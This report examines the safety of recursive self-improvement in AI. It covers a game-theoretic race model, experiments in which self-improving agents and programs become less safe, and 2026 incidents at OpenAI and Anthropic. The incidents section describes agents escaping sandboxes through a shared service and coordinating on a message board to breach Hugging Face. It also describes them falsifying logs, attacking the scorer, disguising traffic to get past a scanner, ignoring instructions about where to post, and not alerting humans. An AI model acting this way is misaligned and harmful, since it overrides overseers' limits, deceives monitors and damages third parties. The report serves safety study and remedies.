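- At r = 1/4, both players start and each ends up with 1/2, which is better than if neither had started.
- At r = 3/4, both still do better individually by starting, but each ends up with −1/2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.
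- At r = 3/2, starting hurts even the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

But self-improving systems might be either all disastrous or all harmless, with nobody knowing which. A second process would then add no danger, and each player would get 1 − r if both start. At r = 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining and −3/2 by staying out. If neither starts, both get 0. Each player therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, and both prefer that neither starts, which makes this a Stag Hunt.

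Conitzer compares AI companies pursuing recursive self-improvement to two people who like candles and rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well too, because if the house is that flammable, it will burn down anyway. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and then only very large ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect each other to continue with recursive self-improvement because they have always continued with less ambitious work.

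Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between these two extremes. His game can be extended to cover that case. Suppose that one player has already started, and that a second process would add kr to the damage, where k is between 0 and 1. If the second player joins, the newcomer's payoff changes by 1 − kr and the other player's by −kr. With r = 3/2 and k = 1/2, the newcomer gains 0.25 and the other player loses 0.75, so the newcomer has a self-interested reason to join even though the two together lose 0.5. The total loss is larger if people outside the game share the damage but not the benefit.

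So even if a rival is certain to go ahead, it doesn't follow that another company should. The inevitability argument also depends on the newcomer adding little danger or reducing the danger from others. Clune believes that careful people can reduce that danger, and they might, for example by producing safety tools that their rivals adopt. But Recursive has also published the outputs of its benchmark runs for others to build on, which can help rivals improve their systems. To support Clune's argument, the company would need evidence that its safety benefits outweigh the effects of helping rivals.

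Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its arrival date is not fixed. Clune told Schlak that he sees about a 10 per cent chance of it within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. A well-funded company that succeeds could bring the date forward, leaving everyone less time for the safety work that Clune wants to prioritise.

The game is a limited guide because it treats RSI as a button and assumes that the players know r. A real project may start a self-improvement process that goes nowhere, and there may be no single moment of decision, though Conitzer notes that people could create one by defining a clear red line. At an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. Its members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity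 to gaining a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI.

Conitzer attributes the spread to people imagining different outcomes. Some imagine a stronger version of today's AI that acts mainly through computers. Others imagine systems that run factories and build robots but still reason in ways people can follow. Still others imagine systems whose thinking is entirely beyond human understanding. A safeguard that suits the mildest of these outcomes may be useless in the others. Conitzer concludes that nobody can claim that RSI is safe while its risks are so poorly understood, which directly challenges the wording on Recursive's website.

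A company can set conditions for failures it has already seen, even when people disagree about distant outcomes. Sakana could commit to halting a loop whenever an agent tries to change its own limits, and to restarting it only after someone has found out how the agent gained access to those limits. Recursive could plant known reward hacks among its results, publish the share that its checks miss, and pause when that share exceeds a set level.

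## Experiments on whether safety survives self-improvement

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have used small improvement loops to test whether a system that starts safe stays safe, and whether engineers can undo any damage they discover. Plans for self-improving AI tend to assume one or the other. In these experiments, safety usually declined, and some loops kept running a program that had failed its tests even though a correct one was available. A company that halts a loop after finding a fault still has to remove it, and by then the faulty program may already be in use, the next generation may be starting from it, and its shortcut may have spread into stored notes or training data.

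### How later generations inherit a fault

Gong and colleagues use the term "evolutionary safety" for the study of how a system keeps, loses or regains its safety properties as it builds on its own improvements. A failure falls within this study only if it affects later versions, influences which changes come next, or spreads to other systems. They describe six overlapping types:

- Intent drift: the system's working priorities move away from its intended goals.
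- Error accumulation: later updates build on an earlier mistake.
- Experience contamination: false or misleading information gets into material that the system stores and reuses.
- Safety-property erosion: a constraint weakens while performance improves.
- Evaluator drift and selection distortion: the standard for judging updates changes, or a fixed standard has a bias.
- Inheritance and propagation: an unsafe tendency reaches descendants or other systems.

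Gong and colleagues base their classification on other teams' experiments, which they acknowledge do not necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated self-improvement. The same failure in several descendants may have a common cause rather than being inherited, so they require researchers who claim inheritance to remove the suspected source, prevent the system from encountering it again, and test whether the effect remains.

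*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims into three levels. An update-level claim is that one accepted change meets the requirements. A successor-level claim is that the requirements still hold after later versions have inherited and used the change. A meta-improvement claim is about how the self-improvement loop produces and checks changes, and it requires comparing the old method with the revised one. The survey also distinguishes between results from self-improving systems, evidence about related systems, and untested arguments. Most of the experiments below support claims at the first two levels.

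### Four ways for an agent to become less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improved their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of steps an agent follows). They studied harm that arises from an agent's own improvement, without anyone deliberately training it to misbehave.

Their clearest result is for memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Without its notes, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests. With the notes in its prompt and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The experiment only compared notes with no notes, so some of the fall in refusals may have come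 from having any block of coding advice in the prompt, rather than from what the agent had learned.

A second experiment gave seven leading models records of past conversations and their ratings. In over 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even where this harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a gunshot victim and suggested breathing deeply. Without the records, the same models gave no unsafe responses. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment measures how models use misleading experience, not how often they would collect it.

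In another experiment, a customer-service agent collected its own experience for 100 rounds. It behaved well until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A stored fault spreads in this way when the agent turns one event into a general rule and drops the circumstances that would have limited it.

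Safety declined more gradually when models trained on their own output. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Every model the researchers tested became less safe, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They measured safety every ten steps over 200 training steps and found a steady downward trend. Regular tests would probably catch a decline like this, but the refund agent could have passed one test and failed badly before the next.

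To test workflows, the researchers used AFlow, a system that searched for the arrangement of steps that scored best on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and combined them, with a preference for detailed answers. For a harmful request, this could mean choosing a working malicious program over a harmless imitation.

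The results of the tool experiments are harder to interpret as a loss of safety. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate test, the best of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of outside software projects that contained hidden malicious code. Neither test compares an agent before and after improvement, so the results show weaknesses that self-improvement could preserve, but not that it caused them.

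| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses, Absolute-Zero 7B | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Refusals of projects with hidden malicious code, Qwen3-235B | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

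The remedy for weights was a short round of safety training. The other remedies were added instructions, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Where there was an original level of safety to return to, none of the remedies restored it. But these remedies were light, and the results are little evidence about stronger ones, such as rejecting a workflow that fails a safety test.

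### A controlled test of persistence and repair

Before-and-after scores show that safety fell, but they don't explain why a loop would keep a version that people know to be unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, designed their experiments to answer this question. (They are a different team from the developers of the DGM.)

Their programs perform actions that need permission: reading protected data, writing files inside a permitted folder, using tools under a limited approval, and acting for a simulated user who can withdraw consent. A language model called the editor rewrites the program in each generation but does not change itself. In most runs, its task is to rewrite the program so that it uses fewer resources and still obeys the same permission rules. Every run starts from a correct program called the founder. The test environment keeps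 its own record of what each program does, and a program that refuses everything does not count as correct.

In the consent task, asking the user for permission costs 12 units and carrying out the action costs 1, so an editor can cut costs by having the program remember an earlier answer. Suppose a program stores a permission with the version number of an access token and asks again only when that number changes. The program passes all its tests. Then the service introduces delegated permissions, which make one person's access depend on another's. If the second person loses access, the stored permission becomes invalid but the token's version number stays the same. The program keeps acting without permission, while the founder, which checks every time, remains correct.

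Zhang and colleagues separated three decisions that a simple loop might make with a single score: whether to trust a program's past evaluation, whether the program may run now, and which program the editor should revise next. In each experiment, they changed one of these and kept the other two the same.

### Old scores and permission to run

The researchers ran 72 histories with three editors: Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For four generations, every program had to pass the full set of tests. The researchers then changed the permission rules, as in the delegation example, and added tests for the new rules. All the founders still worked after this change, but 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. Sonnet's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, and Qwen's stayed correct.

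Some of the loops kept an archive of earlier programs. In these loops, the researchers varied whether the program for the editor to revise and the program to run were chosen by their old scores or had to pass the new tests.

| Program to edit | Program to run | Histories ending unsafe (of 72) | Unsafe versions run (of 432) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 132 |
| New tests | Old scores | 22 | 132 |
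| Old scores | New tests | 0 | 0 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the program chosen for editing did not change which program ran. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the editor had just produced a version that passed the new tests, but the loop kept running the old one because its recorded score was higher. Loops without an archive fixed the fault quickly.

This complicates the case for archives, which accounted for most of the DGM's improvement. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the DGM's own code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also searches for better programs. They ran 48 histories with GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet. Old scores kept 22 unsafe programs running through the hundredth edit, although every one of those archives contained a correct alternative. (The match with the 22 above comes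 from separate runs.)

In one of the DGM histories, the third edit had a recorded score of about 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive, but the loop was still choosing the third at edit 100. When the researchers updated the stored scores, the loop switched to the thirteenth before the editor had written any new code.

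Updating the scores across all 48 histories left no program unsafe on the original tests. The researchers then ran separate tests with combinations of events that had never appeared in the loop. After the same number of edits, 25 histories ended unsafe with old scores and 3 with updated ones, while the number of fully correct programs rose from 6 to 43. Out-of-date scores therefore caused most of the problem, but the original tests also missed some faults.

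The DGM never faced this situation, because its programming benchmarks did not change their permission rules. The researchers also chose a rule change that would expose careless saving of permissions. But access rules do change in real services. In a further test with Casbin, a real access-control library, old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe. This time the programs that stayed unsafe were Sonnet's, so the editor's strength alone does not explain the failures.

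### When every proposal fails

A loop also needs a rule for generations in which nothing passes. In the experiments, the editor makes two proposals per generation. Call the current program w₍g−1₎, and let A be whichever of the current program and the two proposals pass the tests. A common-sense rule is

next program = the best program in A, if A is not empty; otherwise w₍g−1₎.

The rule sounds cautious because it rejects changes that fail. But if the current program has failed as well, the rule leaves it running.

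Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases across the two editors, the current program and both proposals failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the founder made all 14 safe. This result follows almost directly from the rule, since the founder was correct. The frequency of such cases is more informative, and it depends heavily on the editor. In a longer study of 198 histories, the loops ran unsafe programs 346 times after full testing had begun. Each time, the tests had rejected all three candidates and the loop had kept the same code. Qwen was the editor in 345 of these cases.

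Under FMEA, this failure would get the best possible detection rating even though the unsafe program would still be running. STPA describes it better, as a controller continuing an action for too long. Tests can detect a fault without removing it, so a plan has to specify what happens after a failed test.

Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. When the researchers changed the permission rules, they also examined the latest program in each of the 72 histories that had passed the complete old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these took unauthorised actions and 15 made other mistakes. If no earlier version passes, the remaining option is to pause. The researchers tested this by adding a requirement that made every existing program invalid, including the founder. Of 24 histories, 23 recovered after one generation and the last after two. Pausing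 avoided the one unsafe generation that the other rule allowed, but no work was done in the meantime.

Checking only the final program would miss much of this unsafe behavior. In the longer study, 39 of Sonnet's 66 histories were unsafe at some point, yet all 66 ended with a correct program.

### Which version to repair

Where a repair starts can matter as much as the information the editor receives. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe during earlier runs with three models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder. Each model tried to repair its own failures for six generations. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with only 1 when they started again from the founder, and no case turned out worse. More detailed feedback also seemed to help models that edited the failed program, with 14 still unsafe instead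 of 20, but that difference could be due to chance.

The starting point mattered less for stronger editors. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs from either starting point, and Sonnet left one unsafe when it edited the failed code. A team with a capable editor therefore has less reason to discard its recent work, but it still needs a safe program to run during the repair.

One consent program checked that the user's stored agreement covered the same action, had uses left and had not expired, but it did not check whether the user had since withdrawn it. In a test with two requests before the withdrawal and two after, the program carried out all four. A repaired version added a single comparison with the current state and refused the last two requests. It also asked the user four times instead of once, which raised the cost of the test from 16 to 50 units. A self-improvement loop that compared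 the two programs on cost alone would pick the faulty one.

### Selection on cost and the price of safety

The main study followed 288 starting points across the four tasks for 12 generations. The ordinary test suite covered only half of the test categories for the first three generations and all of them afterwards. In the consent task, loops that edited the current program to reduce cost switched from a safe program to an unsafe one 61 times, even though the editors had instructions to preserve every permission rule. Skipping a check saved money, and 60 of the 61 switches lowered the cost. The tests did not yet penalise skipped checks.

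| Method, with the aim of reducing cost | Consent histories ending unsafe (of 72) | Fully correct programs, all tasks (of 288) | Average running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

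The unsafe method saves the most, but some of the savings come from programs that skip necessary checks or leave work undone. The safest methods still save over 43 per cent. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented harm but did not repair the programs, and 35 of them still did not finish their permitted work.

These savings do not include the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next replaces it, testing costs more than the savings. At 100 batches per version, the total cost of the rollback method falls to about 65 per cent of the founder's. Thorough testing therefore pays for itself in a widely used system, but a team that replaces its program every few hours would have a financial reason to cut testing.

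*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is an inevitable result of optimising hard against a score, because any score leaves out some of what people want. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong for small, well-defined tasks, where every program ended up correct when full testing was used from the start. The argument gets more support from the tests with unfamiliar combinations of events, which exposed faults in programs that had passed every other test.

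### Faults that reach the weights

Zhang and colleagues changed only code, which people can inspect and restore. A fault in a model's weights is harder to remove. When a model helps choose training data, the choice may depend on a measure unrelated to safety. In one example from Yang and colleagues' survey, developers filtered web text with a classifier trained on a model's judgements of educational value. Such a filter could easily keep a clear explanation of an unsafe shortcut.

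Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model passed a behavioural trait to another through generated data that did not visibly express it. In another experiment they cite, hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training. Both results make inheritance through weights plausible, but they don't measure how often it would happen in an ordinary improvement loop.

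Reward hacking may also spread to behaviour that the original score never measured. According to Gong and colleagues, Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found that models that had learned to exploit the rewards used to train them in reinforcement learning (RL) also misbehaved more broadly when they worked as agents. If this holds outside the settings Anthropic studied, a faulty score could damage more than the skill it was meant to improve.

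A separate test found a weaker effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in coding rewards. All of them scored 0 per cent on the main test for misalignment, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no difference. The researchers then tested for deception and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behaviour. They also found that a feature they associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the altered GPT-4o. The two studies used different models and training, so they don't directly contradict each other.

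*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the further concern that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer who applies a remedy and repeats the original test might then get a clean result, even though the misalignment remains in the model that trains or writes data for the next generation. Tests after a remedy therefore need to cover situations that the remedy did not.

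### Small loops with fixed editors

By Pu and colleagues' definition, the experiments so far fall short of full RSI. They represent a self-improving system by its task policy h, the choices B that govern how it learns, and a function U that revises those choices. With F as feedback,

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁).

The system counts as recursive only if it also revises U and uses the revised version in later cycles. Zhang and colleagues kept the editor and its method fixed, and Shao and colleagues mostly tested agents that updated themselves by fixed procedures.

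Hyperagents, the DGM successor that can rewrite its own improvement procedure, comes closer. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack in which a contaminated benchmark led the system to adopt a lasting insecure instruction. According to Pu and colleagues, later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. The clean benchmark no longer encouraged the instruction, but it created no pressure to delete it. This is direct evidence that a fault can outlast its source, though in this case an attacker planted the fault. Pu and colleagues find that studies of revised improvement methods have focused more on gains in ability than on whether safety and human control held up.

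The experiments are also short and small. Shao and colleagues' coding agent accumulated memories for three rounds, and Zhang and colleagues' longest histories had 100 edits to a single component. Zhang and colleagues had a correct founder, precise permission rules and tests they assumed were right. A laboratory that automates its research may have none of these. Such a laboratory cannot solve a new problem by returning to an old model that could not do the work, and people may disagree about what a safe result would be.

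Self-improvement did not always make agents less safe. Zhang and colleagues also tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, which improved how they used their conversation history over six generations. The researchers withdrew a customer's permission for a change, added four exchanges of neutral conversation, and checked whether the agent would still try to make the change. The agents did so in 42 of 224 trials before self-improvement and 40 of 224 afterwards, so they were already unsafe at the start and self-improvement barely changed this.

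## The containment failures of 2026

Plans for automated AI research usually assume that test environments are isolated, that agents stay within their tasks, and that someone is monitoring them. In 2026, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic tested all three assumptions. They happened during evaluations, ordinary training runs and limited internal use. None of the systems was in a closed improvement loop, but such a loop would use similar infrastructure, agents and supervision.

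In the most serious incident, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses the agents' messages and written reasoning. The three investigators did this work for METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report.

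### An isolated test with a shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, which left the sandbox as the main barrier. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they escaped through it.

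About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of them, or 22 per cent of the set, had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent trained not to give up is likely to look for an invalid solution when its task has no valid one.

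### Warnings before the breach

Agents had been getting around the isolation for about two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

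On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued until the volume of agent activity crashed the service on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and found a new way to leave messages.

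Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. The decision of 27 June is the most instructive of them, because the tool raised an alert and people correctly identified the cause, but no rule required them to stop the run. Some of the experimental loops in the previous section failed in the same way when they kept running a program that the tests had rejected.

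The repair in early July fixed particular flaws in the service, but agents in separate sandboxes could still reach it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. In STPA terms, their process model included the compromised software but not the agents using it to cooperate.

### From 10 to 20 July

- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online and shared them on the message board.
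- **11 July:** Agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server in the early morning and were running their own commands on the company's systems by the afternoon.
- **12 July:** Less than 13 hours after running their first command, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents had stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but could not establish why.
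- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said that it had told the police. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
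- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI revealed unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The next day, OpenAI announced that its models were involved. This was ten days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face and eight days after Hugging Face shut them out. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production worker systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

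Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and neither report indicates that an OpenAI safeguard ended it. The agents' separate actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. If the agents had left that infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

### How isolated agents came to cooperate

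OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also asked for volunteers to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but produce information for everyone else, and some agreed. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

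This cooperation undermines a common way of estimating risk. The calculation for STOP's sandbox earlier in this report treated each attempt to get out as independent, which is reasonable if programs cannot communicate. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding an exit. If they work separately, the expected number that get out is one. If the first to succeed tells all the others, the expected number is

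1,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 632.

The probability that at least one agent finds an exit is about 63 per cent in both cases, but the number of agents that follow it differs. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of one agent in one sandbox can badly underestimate the damage a thousand agents might do.

### What the agents were looking for

The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

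To pass a task, an agent had to submit secret text as proof that it had broken into the target software. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to derive this text without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by other means. They therefore tried to make a false success look real by swapping the target for an easier one, altering their records, and interfering with the scoring. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs or clues to how the scorer worked.

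OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had. The deterrent made matters worse, because agents that expected a check on their methods put far more effort into getting around it than the cheating itself required. Evaluators should still check for cheating, but they should expect persistent agents to treat a check as one more obstacle, and should keep the scorer where agents cannot reach it.

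The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. The two motives overlap, because the record of an earlier attempt could show both an answer and how the scorer had treated it.

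Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they imply different fixes. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the incentive if the agents were mainly looking for answers. It would do little if they were mainly trying to work out how the scorer worked, and in that case removing the impossible tasks would probably help more.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part because the activity looked malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a person. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

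This is a poor result for any plan that relies on agents to report one another unprompted. It is weaker evidence about AI monitors, because they are assigned to report, whereas some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it.

### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system uses AI to read a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring before, but mainly on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads such as evaluations. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after learning which behaviour to look for.

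OpenAI's new alert procedure addresses the failure of 27 June. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety case would. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The monitor's records also need protection. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the records they examined contained false entries, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the discrepancy matters because a monitor that reads an altered record could miss the action it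 is supposed to catch. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, so that was the more reliable record in this case.

The investigators had a similar problem. The records were too long for people to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident that they would have spotted a lie, so in FMEA terms the investigation's own detection rating was uncertain.

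OpenAI also tested the safeguards it uses in its products. ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for everyday use, but a company has to run a model with fewer safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, so it needs its strongest containment for those tests. OpenAI had relied on a sandbox that it designed with less capable attackers in mind.

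### The long-horizon model

OpenAI had already withdrawn one model from internal use for getting around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work unattended for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier tests had not revealed how the model would behave when something blocked its progress. Older models usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

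In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest that Recursive also used as a benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service. The contest's instructions were to submit work publicly, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published its method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries used the method, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during an outside evaluation.

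In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was sending until the scanner no longer recognised it. The model explained this openly to the user. Approving actions one at a time failed because each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It also developed new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious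 circumvention.

The severity ratings deserve some doubt. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no harm because it timed out. An FMEA team would normally rate a failure's severity by its effect when it occurs, and account for luck separately.

This account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The company had already learned that persistent models look for ways out and that monitoring single actions is not enough. It had applied those lessons to internal use but ran its evaluations without the same monitoring. A project that finds a new failure mode in one setting needs to check every other setting where it runs the same kind of model.

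### Anthropic's evaluations and the September training run

Anthropic's failures involved test environments that were open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, an outside organisation's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the breaches to between April and July and attributes them to misconfiguration.

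PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. That is a very low rate, about one in 47,000, but automated research depends on running agents in huge numbers, and a million runs at the same rate would produce about 21 such incidents. Anthropic already had the records, but nobody had searched them for this failure until a special review in July.

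OpenAI had another failure after it began tightening its network controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month, citing OpenAI. The company stopped the run. The incident appears to have done little harm, but the new controls either had a gap or did not yet cover that run.

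| Incident | Safeguard relied on | How it failed | Time to detection | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Sandbox without direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through a shared service and cooperated | 9 days to link the breach to OpenAI's agents, though alerts began in June | Separate layers of network control, monitoring of reasoning, a rule for pausing |
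| Long-horizon model | Sandbox and checks on single actions | The model kept looking for gaps and disguised a blocked action | No figure published | Monitoring of whole sequences, new tests, further training |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Test environments meant to be closed | Misconfiguration left a route to real systems | Three to four months for the earliest | Stronger security procedures and organisational changes |
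| Training run of 20 September | Restrictions on internet access | An agent got around them | No more than 5 days | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work |

### The pauses

OpenAI first responded narrowly, by blocking ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. But a company can reliably pause a model only if it knows where every copy is running. Staff had reported every workload in that model family shut down by 23 July, yet on 29 July OpenAI found another version still available and shut that down too.

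The later pauses were broader. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on a two-week pause, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The OECD calls this a temporary halt in AI training, which sounds more general than what Anthropic described.

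By 25 September, OpenAI had also paused other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents probing United States government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

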